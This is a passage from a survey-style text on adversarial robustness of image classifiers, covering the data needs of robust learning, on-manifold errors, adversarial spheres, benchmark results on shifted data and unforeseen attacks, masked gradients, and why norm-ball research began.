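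### How robustness increases the need for data

Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, finding it may take more examples than finding one that is merely accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove this for two classes with normal distributions centred at θ and −θ. The vector θ has d coordinates of typical size 1, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ of up to about d^(1/4). A single training example is then enough for a clean error of at most 1%. For robustness to ℓ∞ attacks of a fixed size ε, the number of examples needed is roughly

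n ≈ ε²√d

up to constants and a factor of log d. The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm, so better training methods cannot get around it.

The √d can be explained with a simple classifier whose weights are the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Each weight has noise of size σ/√n. On a clean test input, the errors from different weights mostly cancel, but an ℓ∞ attacker can push every feature against its weight at once, so the errors add up. Keeping their total effect small requires εσ/√n to be below a constant, so n must be at least about ε²σ², or ε²√d.

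The number of examples needed for robustness can vary greatly with the data. When every feature takes only two values, linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first thresholds its input does not. This is consistent with MNIST networks being unusually easy to make robust. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that, under attack, classified almost all training images correctly but only 47% of test images. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of test images correctly.

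This theorem concerns robust accuracy and doesn't explain why clean accuracy falls. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) addresses that question with an example where the best predictor is both accurate and robust. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and a few lie slightly above or below a whole number. The correct output is always the nearest whole number, so the correct function is a staircase.

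With few training examples, ordinary training fits a straight line, which is right at every whole number and slightly wrong at the rare inputs in between. Adversarial training requires a flat step around each training point. The resulting staircase is more complex than the line and is often wrong at whole numbers missing from the training set. With 40 examples, adversarial training had a higher clean error than ordinary training. Poor optimisation cannot be the cause, because the loss is convex and so has no false minima. Adversarial training had the lower clean error with 25,000 examples, which included every whole number.

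Raghunathan and colleagues found a similar trend when they trained on subsets of CIFAR-10. On the full training set, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, although both networks classified every training image correctly. The gap was wider when they used fewer images, and they extrapolated that enough data would close it. People do not have to label the extra data. In robust self-training, an ordinary model labels new examples, and a second model trains adversarially on both the original and new examples. In the staircase problem, 1,000 unlabelled points removed most of the gap.

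More training data can also worsen the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues varied the size of the training set and found that adversarial training helped clean accuracy when examples were few, especially on MNIST, and hurt it when they were plentiful. On MNIST, Raghunathan and colleagues found a benefit that shrank with more data but never became a loss, and they attribute the difference to how they initialised the network. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020), as its title suggests, describes the opposite of the staircase effect. More data should therefore help only when the perturbations leave the best answer unchanged and the main difficulty is learning a more complex function.

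Poor generalisation remains a large part of the problem on real images, whatever its cause. Yang and colleagues found that adversarial training reached 99.8% clean accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but 83.5% on test images. They then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's output. On SVHN, this raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%, though an ordinary network with dropout had 96.7% clean accuracy. Dropout could not have improved both accuracy and robustness if the two were in direct conflict at this level. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise emphasises the amount of training data as the main difficulty in learning robust classifiers that generalise.

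### Errors on the data manifold

An attack can make an image unrealistic or turn it into a different realistic image, and errors on these two kinds of image relate differently to accuracy on ordinary test data. Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example as a realistic input that the model misclassifies although its original class is still the most probable.

1. Train a generative model for each class, with an encoder that turns an image into a short code and a decoder that turns the code back into an image.
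2. Change the code of a test image slightly, in the direction that raises the classifier's loss.
3. Decode the result and check whether the classifier now makes a mistake.

Attacks restricted to the manifold of realistic images make meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten "8" or the collar of a pullover. Ordinary attacks produce patterns that look like noise. To test how ordinary attacks move images relative to the manifold, Stutz and colleagues generated a dataset by shifting, rotating and stretching letters from 1,000 typefaces, so they knew its manifold exactly. The closest realistic image to an attacked letter was almost always the original letter, which means the attacks had left the manifold at nearly a right angle.

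Stutz and colleagues then trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more images, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed unless the networks had adversarial training. They conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, and that ordinary robustness is largely independent of generalisation for a fixed architecture and training method. Training on on-manifold attacks also reduced test error, most clearly on the letters. Training on ordinary attacks raised test error on the letters, but roughly twice as much training data brought clean accuracy back to the level of ordinary training.

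These results depend on the assumptions that realistic images lie on a low-dimensional manifold and that the generative model reproduces it well. For photographs of faces, many of the generated images were not very realistic, and on-manifold training helped less. Most of the tests used small greyscale images of letters, digits and clothes, so they provide only indirect evidence about ImageNet.

### Adversarial spheres

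On-manifold errors are ordinary errors, but a test set may be far too small to reveal them. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) demonstrate this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), using two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, each representing one class. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points. An attack that could move points only along their own sphere still found errors. On the inner sphere, these were an average of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

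The isoperimetric argument already applied to noise explains why. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, with μ at most one half, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

−Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n

With n = 500, reducing the error rate from 1% to one in ten million increases the distance only from 0.10 to 0.23. Clean accuracy and robustness therefore don't conflict on the spheres, because a model can become much more robust only by making far fewer clean errors. A model with no errors has no on-manifold adversarial examples.

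A network with a quadratic activation function learned a perfect boundary after training on unlimited fresh data. With one million training points, it made no errors on 20 million test points but remained vulnerable to adversarial examples, because most of its 500 boundary coefficients were wrong in ways that usually cancelled out. Even when Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect boundary, further training reduced the average loss and introduced adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that makes almost no errors on the spheres, with or without an attack, after training on a modest amount of data.

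The theorem assumes data spread evenly over a sphere, but Gilmer and colleagues show that MNIST isn't distributed this way. They constructed a hypothetical error set that contains 1% of the digits, yet the average distance from a digit to the set is 6.59. For a real network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was 1.3. Test error alone therefore doesn't force errors on MNIST to be this close, and robustness could improve considerably without an improvement in clean accuracy.

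### Attacked images as extra training data

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) improved accuracy on clean images by also training on attacked ones, using a method called AdvProp. They argue that earlier attempts failed partly because of batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal activations by their mean and variance in each batch. These statistics differ between clean and attacked images, so values computed on a mixture suit neither. AdvProp uses separate normalisation layers for the two kinds of image during training, then discards the layers for attacked images.

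With EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, AdvProp raised clean ImageNet accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2%. Networks smaller than EfficientNet-B4 gained at most 0.4 points. On a ResNet-50, mixing clean and attacked images without separate layers lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, whereas AdvProp raised it by 0.4 points. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reimplemented AdvProp and reported a gain of 0.8 points on ResNet-50.

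Separate normalisation is only part of the explanation. EfficientNet-B7 reached 85.1% accuracy when Xie and colleagues mixed ordinary and attacked images without it, and they suggest that large networks and weak attacks also reduce the conflict. Their results show that attacked images can be good data augmentation, but because they don't report accuracy under attack, they don't show that a robust network can be more accurate than an ordinary one.

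### Robust networks on new tasks

Transfer learning adapts a network trained on one dataset to another dataset. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet networks on 12 new classification tasks. They either trained only a new linear classifier on the network's internal features or retrained the whole network. They measured accuracy on clean images.

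| New task | New classifier only: ordinary → robust | Whole network: ordinary → robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% → 95.5% | 97.7% → 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% → 81.2% | 86.2% → 89.2% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% → 44.2% | 86.2% → 86.3% |
| Food | 65.7% → 69.3% | 88.6% → 89.1% |
| Flowers | 91.8% → 92.1% | 97.1% → 96.9% |
| Mean of all 12 | 68.5% → 73.6% | 86.6% → 87.3% |

The robust networks did better on average, although they were less accurate on ImageNet. When only a new classifier was trained, much of the gain came from the two CIFAR datasets, and the mean gain on the other ten was 2.7 points. When the whole network was retrained, the mean gain over all 12 tasks fell to less than one point. Robust networks were also better starting points for locating and outlining objects in images.

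Salman and colleagues think accuracy and robustness separately improve transfer. Among networks trained at the same ℓ2 radius of 3, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on CIFAR-10. The best radius was 3 for CIFAR-10, 1 for CIFAR-100, and about ten times smaller for most other tasks. They suggest that tasks with fine visual distinctions need smaller radii because a network trained at a large radius ignores small differences. Choosing the radius for each task gave the robust networks an extra setting to tune, although Salman and colleagues used separate training runs to choose it and to measure the result.

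### The accuracy of current robust models

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard, published up to 2024, with ordinary models. In the table, "clean loss" is the mean difference between robust models and ordinary models of exactly the same architecture. It covers only the robust models for which Bunzel could find a match.

| Benchmark and attack | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Clean loss | Clean accuracy of the ten most robust | Best ordinary model |
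|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points | 93.8% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points | 74.9% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 77.9% | 91.0% |

Comparing robust models with the best ordinary model exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because the ordinary model may be larger or have trained on far more data. Comparing models with the same architecture may understate the loss, since some of the robust models used extra training data.

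The most robust CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞ attacks has 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy, a difference of about 18 points. The difference is often larger on ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports AutoAttack results for several leaderboard models on 1,000 images. A ConvNeXt-S had 75.0% clean and 53.6% robust accuracy, and the vision transformer Swin-B had 79.1% and 53.1%.

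Bunzel found that the gap in clean accuracy between robust models and the best ordinary models has narrowed over the years, but in the most recent year it was still at least 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on ImageNet. New defences continue to lose some clean accuracy in exchange for robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that its method raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 5 points under a set of attacks, with a modest loss of clean accuracy.

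ΔCLIP, the 2025 model adversarially trained on about a billion web images, is the clearest recent sign that scale can narrow the gap between clean and robust accuracy. On ImageNet, it has 74.8% clean accuracy and 60.0% robust accuracy, a gap of about 15 points, compared with 21 for the ConvNeXt-S. How much clean accuracy ΔCLIP lost through adversarial training is unknown because there is no undefended version to compare it with. The question-answering model that Malik and colleagues hardened lost only 2.6 points on clean images, but its accuracy still halved under the strongest attack.

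## When an adversarial score overestimates or underestimates general robustness

Robust accuracy guarantees a minimum accuracy on shifted data only if four premises hold, and most real shifts break at least one of them. The best robust ImageNet models are more accurate on attacked images from the ordinary test set than on unattacked images from shifted datasets. A low score can also underestimate general robustness, since some models with almost no robust accuracy do better on shifted data than leading adversarially trained models.

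### The lower-bound argument and its premises

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that if an attack covers a well-defined set of perturbations, a model's accuracy under that attack is a lower bound on its accuracy under any perturbation in the set. If 60% of test images stay correctly classified under the worst change the set allows, at least 60% stay correctly classified under whatever change occurs in practice. The argument needs four premises:

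- Coverage: every shifted input is a test input plus a change inside the perturbation set.
- Labels: no change in the set alters the correct label.
- Attack strength: the attack finds an error whenever the set contains one.
- Starting inputs: the images that evaluators attack come from the same distribution as the images that the shift will change.

Coverage may fail only in part. Suppose a model has robust accuracy R, and a share p of the shifted inputs stay inside the perturbation set. The guarantee then weakens to

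accuracy on shifted data ≥ R − (1 − p)

because the inputs that leave the set could all be ones that the model would otherwise have classified correctly. With R = 60% and p = 90%, the guaranteed minimum is 50%. With p = 40%, it is zero. For most common corruptions, which move images much further than the usual attack radius, p is probably close to zero.

A different attack could in principle cover changes that ℓp attacks miss. Researchers have built attacks that rotate, shear or recolour an image, or that change it with a generative model. But Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that most of these attacks are hard to compute, because standard gradient methods work poorly on them. They also suspect that ℓp-robust networks do badly on some natural shifts because ℓp distances don't match real changes to images.

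### Robust accuracy on 23 kinds of shifted data

*OODRobustBench* is the largest test of what happens when coverage fails or the starting inputs change. It evaluates 706 models, 519 of them trained for the study. All but 15 were adversarially trained, either on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 attacks of 0.5, or on ImageNet with ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255.

The benchmark has 23 dataset shifts: 15 common corruptions, four natural shifts for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. The developers recorded each model's accuracy on the shifted images, then attacked those images with the kind of attack used in the model's training. A model's overall score gives equal weight to its average over corruptions and its average over natural shifts. Because corruptions come in five severities, each model needed 80 rounds of attacks. That was too many for AutoAttack, so the developers used MM5, which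 is about 32 times faster and gave robust accuracies within 0.16 points of AutoAttack's on average.

They also tested six shifts in the type of attack, this time on the original test images. One attack uses a larger radius than in training, and another uses a different norm. ReColor changes an image's colours and StAdv warps its shape. The last two, PPGD and LPA, limit the perceptual distance LPIPS instead of the change in pixel values. The table gives the average loss of robust accuracy in percentage points.

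| Training setting | Loss under dataset shift | Loss under new attacks | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 42 | 31 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 27 | 22 | 24 |

Some of the new attacks are stronger than the ones used in training, which accounts for part of the loss. Models in the ℓ2 setting were trained at a radius of 0.5, but the test includes ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, whose ℓ2 length can reach 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image. Stronger attacks don't explain the losses under dataset shift, because the attack stays the same and only the images change.

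Individual models show how the lower bound can fail. The first three models in the next table had the highest robust accuracy in their settings. CARD-Deck ranked first on RobustBench's separate leaderboard for common corruptions.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on shifted data, no attack | Robust accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 78.9% | 59.8% | 45.8% | 23.6% |
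| WideResNet, CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 80.0% | 60.8% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 93.2% | 70.7% | 76.0% | 44.4% |
| CARD-Deck, CIFAR-10 | 96.5% | 1.0% | 83.5% | 0.5% |

Swin-L's accuracy on shifted data was 14 points below its robust accuracy, so treating robust accuracy as a minimum would have overestimated its performance. For the ℓ2 model, the gap was 5 points. The ℓ∞ model on CIFAR-10 did score higher on shifted data than under attack, but its robust accuracy didn't guarantee this because most of the shifts lie outside the perturbation ball.

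The last column shows the effect of changing the starting inputs. Attacks of the same size left Swin-L with 59.8% accuracy on ordinary test images but only 23.6% on shifted ones. Robust accuracy on the original test set therefore also overestimates how well a model will resist attacks on unfamiliar images.

### How well robust accuracy predicts results on shifted data

A biased measure can still be useful if its bias is predictable. *OODRobustBench* reports that, for most dataset shifts, robust accuracy on the original images linearly predicts robust accuracy on the shifted ones, explaining over 90% of the variation. Clean accuracy on the original images predicted clean accuracy on the shifted images about as well.

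The benchmark's developers found no evident correlation between robust accuracy and accuracy on unattacked shifted images for CIFAR-10 models, and only a weak one for ImageNet models. A team choosing among robust CIFAR-10 models for use on unfamiliar images should therefore compare their clean accuracy, unless it also expects attacks.

Robust accuracy on ordinary images predicted robust accuracy on shifted images less well when the shift was noise, fog, contrast loss, ImageNet-A or CIFAR10-R, a set of artistic renditions. For these shifts, the correlation fell further when the developers left out models with poor results, so the trend is least reliable for the best models. One defence, HAT, had 60.9% robust accuracy on ordinary images but lost 46 points on images with Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9 points. Its rank among the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models fell from 22nd to 57th when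 the ranking included shifts. Another model rose from 70th to 3rd, mainly because it resisted the new attacks well.

Models with higher robust accuracy also lost more percentage points under distribution shift. The top CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ model fell from 70.7% to an average of 40.1% across dataset and attack shifts, while one of the weaker models fell from 43.3% to 25.0%. The developers see this as a sign of diminishing returns, but the two models lost nearly the same share of their original robust accuracy, 43% and 42%.

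The developers then extended each line to a hypothetical model with perfect robust accuracy on the original images:

predicted limit = slope × 100 + intercept

A model with 100% robust accuracy on the original test data would have a robust accuracy under dataset shift of 66% in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ setting, 71% in the ℓ2 setting and 43% on ImageNet. These limits are uncertain because they are extrapolated far beyond current results; the best ImageNet model reaches only 60% on the original data. Still, current progress on clear ImageNet images carries over only slightly to attacks on foggy ones. The slope is about 0.1, so ten more points of robust accuracy on clear images bring about one more in fog.

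Evaluators may be able to estimate robust accuracy on a new dataset without labels. Researchers measured how often two robust models give the same answer on attacked images. Agreement on shifted images followed agreement on the original images almost exactly, both for a newly drawn CIFAR-10 test set and for impulse noise. Earlier researchers had used the same pattern to estimate ordinary accuracy from unlabelled data.

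### Attacks that the model did not meet in training

An adversarial score may also fail to predict robustness to attacks that make a different kind of change. In *OODRobustBench*, robust accuracy under one ℓp attack predicted accuracy under other norms and radii, and under ReColor, fairly well. But in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ setting, it had almost no relation to accuracy under StAdv or LPA.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark called ImageNet-UA for this problem. Its first version contains six attacks that defenders are not supposed to use in training: sparse ℓ1 changes, elastic warping, changes to JPEG-compressed data, fog, snow, and a patterned texture called Gabor noise. Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the benchmark compares each model with networks trained specifically against the attack in question:

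score against an attack = 100 × (the model's accuracy, summed over six attack sizes) / (the best accuracy from training against that attack, summed over the same sizes)

Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100 against ℓ∞ attacks of increasing size.

| ℓ∞ training radius | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ attacks | Mean score against the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
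| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to a radius of 4/255, the ℓ∞ score and the score against unforeseen attacks rose together. Between 4/255 and 16/255, the ℓ∞ score rose by 17 points while the score against unforeseen attacks fell by almost five. An evaluator who ran only ℓ∞ attacks would have concluded that the network was still improving. Training on ℓ2 attacks worked better, with a best mean score of 50.7. Training on both norms at once took twice the computation and reached 50.9.

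The snow attack shows that a mild corruption can be harder for a classifier than a severe one. It adjusts the brightness and direction of the snowflakes to cause an error. The light snowflakes it produced caused more errors than heavy snowfall generated at random. Random versions of the new attacks generally had little effect on the classifiers.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019, revised 2023) expanded the benchmark to 19 attacks in the revision. Most of the attacks run PGD on the settings of a visual effect rather than directly on the pixels. The "wood" attack, for example, lays concentric rings over the image and adjusts the waves that form them. The main score is average accuracy over eight of the attacks at medium strength. The researchers also checked with human participants that the changed images kept their meaning.

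| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | Mean accuracy under eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞ training | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, pretrained, no attacks | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
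| DINOv2, pretrained, no attacks | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

Adversarial training clearly helped the ResNet-50 against unforeseen attacks, but comparing ℓ∞ scores across architectures could lead someone to choose the wrong model. ConvNeXt-V2-large misclassified every image under ℓ∞ attack, yet it was almost twice as accurate under unforeseen attacks as the ResNet-50 with ℓ∞ training. DINOv2 was the most accurate under unforeseen attacks, but its accuracy under ℓ∞ attack was less than half of ConvNeXt-base's, even using the 27.7% reported in another of the paper's tables.

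Kaufmann and colleagues nevertheless found a positive correlation between ℓp robustness and robustness to unforeseen attacks across their models. *OODRobustBench* reports a much weaker relation for several non-ℓp attacks, probably in part because it calculated the correlation among robust models only, whereas ImageNet-UA also includes many undefended ones. Robust accuracy can distinguish defended from undefended versions of a network but still rank the defended ones poorly.

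Kaufmann and colleagues also found that accuracy on ImageNet-C tracked accuracy under random versions of their attacks, whereas results under the optimised versions were closer to those under ℓp attacks. For example, snow optimised by an attacker behaves more like an ℓ∞ attack than like ordinary snow. Whether an attacker chooses the change therefore seems to matter as much as what the change looks like.

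Training on more kinds of attack has had mixed results. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues treat each attack as a separate domain and encourage the network to perform equally well on all of them. On CIFAR-10, they report 23.5% accuracy against an ensemble of attacks, compared with 16.9% for the best earlier method. In *OODRobustBench*, the same approach averaged 26.1% under the six new attacks, slightly below the 27.9% of plain adversarial training. That average counts each attack separately, so it does not reward even performance across attacks.

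Combining attacks with ordinary data augmentation looks more promising. On the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-UA, a network trained with ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255 scored 37.3%, and one trained with the augmentation method PixMix scored 15.0%. Using both raised the score to 45.1%. Kaufmann and colleagues did not test whether the combination also helps on natural shifts.

### Worst cases that chance almost never produces

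A lower bound can be valid but of little use, because random noise can miss errors that lie very close to an image. Suppose every CIFAR-10 image has an error 0.25 away, across a flat boundary. An ℓ2 attack with the usual radius of 0.5 then succeeds on every image, so robust accuracy is zero. But by the half-space formula, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 causes an error with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻³⁶.

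The same gap appears in practice with CARD-Deck, which classified 83.5% of shifted images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 1.0%. A ResNet-18 with standard PGD training had 49.4% robust accuracy but classified only 64.6% of the shifted images correctly. Choosing the model with the higher robust accuracy would have meant 19 points lower accuracy on shifted data. PLAT, which comes from Kireev and colleagues' work on corruptions, had 0.1% robust accuracy and classified 80.3% of the shifted images correctly.

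Web-scale models such as CLIP show the same pattern on natural shifts. A robust accuracy near zero is good evidence that an attacker can succeed, but very little evidence about how the model performs when nobody is attacking.

### Weak attacks and masked gradients

If an attack misses errors, measured robust accuracy is too high, and comparisons between defences can be distorted. *OODRobustBench* compared several attacks on the same models. MART, a variant of adversarial training, had 62.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 100 steps and 56.3% under AutoAttack, which is stronger. A ResNet-18 trained partly on generated images had 58.7% and 55.6% under the same two attacks, so MART's lead shrank from 3.9 points to 0.7.

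Masked gradients can inflate a score much more. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to one of eight levels before the network processes the image. Nearly all tiny changes to a pixel leave the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. PGD then finds no errors and the image counts as robust, even though the errors still exist. An attacker who ignores the rounding when computing gradients may find them easily.

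Benchmarks therefore restrict which defences they accept. *OODRobustBench* and RobustBench require models to have generally non-zero gradients, to give the same output for the same input, and to run no optimisation procedure while classifying. These rules exclude many defences that preprocess the image, including some that may work, because researchers haven't agreed on how to test them.

### Noise as a test of defences

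Ford and colleagues proposed checking a defence without gradients, by measuring the defended model's accuracy on images with random noise. They applied this check to published ImageNet defences whose apparent success other researchers had already traced to vanishing gradients. These included reducing the number of colour levels, JPEG compression, moving pixels around, removing noise before classification, and randomly resizing and padding the image. For comparison, they also tested a network trained on Gaussian noise. None of the defences improved accuracy on noisy images.

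The half-space formula explains why such a result is suspicious. Suppose a defence is said to increase the distance to the nearest error from 0.1 to 0.5. If the boundary is nearly flat, the error rate in noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 should fall from 15.9% to about three in ten million. If the error rate does not change, the defence probably has not moved the boundary, and the attack has probably failed to find the errors.

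The test is also easy, because it only requires running the model on noisy images. Robust accuracy is much harder to measure. Ford and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they knew of only one paper on defences, out of hundreds, whose robust accuracy a third party had confirmed.

A defence can do well on noisy images and still fail under attack, because noise can miss nearby adversarial examples. A poor result on noisy images isn't conclusive either, as the adversarially trained MNIST network showed. This test is most useful for photographs, when a defence has a large reported gain under attack but no gain in noise.

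Ford and colleagues recommend scepticism toward any defence that improves ℓp robustness but not robustness to distribution shift. That advice is too broad if it covers every kind of shift. Adversarial training makes networks harder to attack but lowers their accuracy in fog and at low contrast, so anyone who tested it only on those corruptions would wrongly reject it.

### Perturbations that change the correct answer

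Benchmarks keep the original label even when a perturbation changes what the image shows, so they count a prediction of the old label as correct and a prediction of the new, accurate label as an error. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) study invariance-based adversarial examples, in which the correct label changes but the model's prediction does not.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose, for example, that each input has an object value of −1 or +1, whose sign defines the correct class, and a background value of −3 or +3, whose sign matches the class in 95% of cases. One classifier uses only the object and another only the background. An ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 1.5 can turn an object value of +1 into −0.5, which changes the input's correct class, but cannot change the sign of the background value.

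| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, original labels | Accuracy when the background no longer matches the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the object | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Uses the background | 95% | 95% | 50% |

The classifier that uses the object gives the right answer every time, including on the attacked inputs, but has a robust accuracy of zero. The classifier that uses the background is no better than guessing once the correlation no longer holds, yet its robust accuracy is 95%. Robust accuracy therefore underestimates the general robustness of the first classifier and overestimates that of the second.

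Perturbations at the standard radii for photographs are unlikely to change what an image shows, but larger ones can. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe attacks with a much larger radius on adversarially trained ImageNet networks. When these attacks target the label "dog", they add recognisable features of a dog, and people may see the resulting image as one. Designers of new perturbation sets have to check for the same problem. Kang and colleagues stopped increasing the size of an attack once the images confused people or once even networks trained against it fell below 25% accuracy. Their largest attacks may therefore include some images whose original label is no longer clearly right.

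### What each score supports

The table lists what each kind of result allows someone to conclude, assuming that the allowed changes preserve the correct label.

| Result | Reasonable conclusion | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A certified lower bound on robust accuracy | Accuracy will be at least this high under any shift that stays inside the perturbation set | Accuracy under fog, new viewpoints or other changes outside the set |
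| High robust accuracy under a strong attack suite | The model probably resists similar ℓp attacks on similar images | Whether a better attack exists, and how the model handles warping or other new attacks |
| High robust accuracy compared with other robust models | Robust accuracy will probably also be comparatively high under most dataset shifts | Whether the model is more accurate on shifted data when nobody attacks |
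| Robust accuracy near zero | An attacker can cause an error on almost any test image | Accuracy under random corruptions and natural shifts |
| Large gain under attack, no gain in noise | The attack may have missed errors, so the defence needs stronger tests | Whether the defence works through an unusual, far from flat boundary |
| High accuracy on corrupted images | The model copes with those corruptions on average | Robust accuracy, which can still be close to zero |
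| High clean accuracy | Accuracy will probably be comparatively high on many shifted datasets | Robust accuracy, and accuracy on shifts where the usual trend is weak |

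## The argument that adversarial robustness is a first step to wider robustness

Research on tiny perturbations began partly as an exercise. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, recall that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended attacks inside a norm ball as a toy problem. It would be easy to evaluate, and they hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both papers, so the account is first-hand. The argument behind that hope has three premises:

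1. A model that is robust in the wide sense must also withstand tiny changes.
2. The tiny-change problem has a precise definition, so researchers can measure progress on it.
3. Methods or understanding gained on it will help with other kinds of change.

### Whether wide robustness requires resistance to tiny changes

Let W be the set of all changes that leave the correct answer the same, from a faint pattern of pixels to thick fog, and let S be a small norm ball inside W. A model that is right under every change in W is also right under every change in S, so

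accuracy under the worst change in W ≤ accuracy under the worst change in S

If a model has 10% robust accuracy inside the perturbation ball, its worst-case accuracy over a wider set containing that ball cannot exceed 10%. A successful attack with a small perturbation therefore refutes a claim of worst-case robustness over the wider set, even without a mathematical description of fog or new viewpoints.

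No such inequality holds if wide robustness means good average accuracy under shift. CARD-Deck, for example, has high accuracy on shifted images but near-zero robust accuracy. Even a worst-case goal may not cover tiny changes. Suppose a health service requires a tumour classifier to be 90% accurate at the worst of its 20 hospitals. A classifier could meet that standard and still fail under every attack, because no hospital alters pixels to deceive it.

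Which meaning of robustness matters depends partly on whether anyone is attacking the model. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers to say whether their motive is security or something else, such as better generalisation. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and found no compelling case. For example, an attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture to evade a copyright filter, because viewers will tolerate it. An attacker can also submit ordinary inputs until the model makes a mistake, and a defence that lowers accuracy on such inputs makes this easier.

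Goodfellow dissents from part of this in the paper itself. In his view, an ordinary test set doesn't necessarily reflect the conditions in which people will use a model, and security depends on how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error. He recommends choosing a model according to how often attackers are likely to appear. If they alter a share a of the inputs, then

expected accuracy = (1 − a) · clean accuracy + a · robust accuracy

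Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defended model is preferable to an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. For the CIFAR-10 networks of Ilyas and colleagues, the formula gives a threshold of about 6%. A stronger attack would raise both thresholds.

Even where robustness to tiny changes is necessary, it need not come first. Good performance on random changes is also necessary for resisting an attacker who can choose among them, because average error can't exceed worst-case error. Gilmer and colleagues therefore recommend starting with random transformations that preserve an image's content, which are easy to test, and only then turning to attackers with full knowledge of the model.

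### A precise target that is hard to measure

Researchers usually need a person to label images from outside a test set, but the norm ball lets them give any image within ε of a labelled photograph that photograph's label. They therefore have an unlimited supply of difficult labelled inputs and a single score on which groups can compete. For ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 46% for the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues to 75.3% for the best model in Bunzel's comparison. Nobody has a comparable single number for robustness to natural shifts, because each dataset captures a different shift.

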